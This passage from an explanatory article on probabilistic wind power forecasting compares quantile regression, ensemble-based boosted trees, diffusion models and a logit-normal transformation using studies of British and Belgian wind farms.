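The same applies to conformalised quantile regression, which Bruninx and colleagues used. It shifts the lower and upper quantiles outwards by the same amount everywhere. A shift of 0.02 changes an interval of 0.30 to 0.70 into 0.28 to 0.72, but it changes an interval of 0.01 to 0.04 into −0.01 to 0.06. Shifting the logits of the quantiles by 0.1 instead changes the same intervals into 0.28 to 0.72 and 0.009 to 0.044. Forecasters could add this to any quantile model without making it more complex, though Bruninx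 and colleagues did not try it.

### From six hours to a week ahead

For horizons beyond about six hours, the leading methods combine weather forecasts with boosted trees. Dantas and Browell tested several of these methods on 73 British wind farms for horizons from 6 to 162 hours, with 2021, 2022 and 2023 as test years. They consider fixed distribution families restrictive because the best family can differ between farms and change over time.

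They distinguish two sources of uncertainty. The weather forecast may be wrong, and even the right weather does not determine the power exactly. Their method treats each separately:

1. Boosted trees estimate the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles of power for given weather.
2. The trees are applied to each of 50 alternative weather forecasts, known as an ensemble.
3. Each of the 50 results becomes a normal curve, centred on the median and with a width that depends on the distance between the other two quantiles.
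4. The average of the 50 distribution functions passes through a beta distribution function, which corrects its calibration, much like the correction G(F) described earlier.
5. Probability outside the range moves onto the bounds, a step they take from Pinson's work on the generalised logit-normal distribution.

Uncertainty about the conversion to power was usually larger than uncertainty about the weather for the first two days, and weather uncertainty dominated after two to three days. A benchmark that used a single detailed weather forecast and quantile trees was best up to a day ahead. Beyond that, the new method did better, and it needed only three tree models per farm instead of 513. When both used weather data with the same time step and variables, the new method was about as good as the benchmark on the first day and better from the second.

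In this method, gamma curves, which cannot go below zero, gave almost the same results as normal curves. Fifty curves with different centres can form a skewed or two-peaked distribution whatever shape each one has. In another benchmark, which fitted one distribution to the whole ensemble, the gamma distribution had a lower CRPS than the truncated normal. Neither comparison included a logit-normal distribution.

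Bruninx and colleagues studied day-ahead forecasts for all nine Belgian offshore farms, training on 2021 to 2023 and testing on 2024. They compared the diffusion model, conformalised quantile regression and natural gradient boosting, in which trees estimate the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution for x. All three had better probabilistic scores than the baseline, a flexible regression method called a Gaussian process. The diffusion model was best, with a CRPS 12% lower and a mean absolute error 5% lower than the baseline's. Using several weather forecasts instead of one improved the point forecasts by 17% on average, a larger effect than the choice between these methods.

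### What a fixed transformation still offers there

Pinson suggested in 2010 that the generalised logit-normal distribution would also suit forecasts from hours to days ahead, provided that the model uses weather forecasts. The two sources of uncertainty are easy to combine on the transformed scale. Let the weather forecast have a wind-speed error with standard deviation d, and let the conversion to power add an independent error with standard deviation σ_c on the scale of y. For a logistic power curve,

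σ² = σ_c² + d²/s²

With s = 1.5 and σ_c = 1, the two sources contribute equally to σ² when d is 1.5 metres per second. If d grows from 1 on the first day to 3 by the fifth, σ² rises from 1.44 to 5, and by then a forecast centred on half output has two peaks. The spread of the weather ensemble can supply a new value of d for each forecast.

This model has few coefficients, so a few months of data may be enough to fit it. Dantas and Browell used two to four years of data. A new farm has no such record, and an older farm's record becomes less useful when turbines are added or replaced. The simple model is also quick to update after every reading, and its joint normal distribution can directly link the errors of several farms or hours.

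A simple model of the transformed series will miss much of what trees can learn from wind direction, temperature and weather at several points around the farm. A forecaster could combine the two by using natural gradient boosting to estimate the mean and standard deviation of the transformed power y instead of the original power x, with censoring for the zeros. The trees would capture the complicated dependence on the weather, while the transformation would keep the forecast within its bounds and account for its skewness. Neither Dantas and Browell nor Bruninx and colleagues tested this combination, so how it compares with quantile trees or a diffusion model is unknown.
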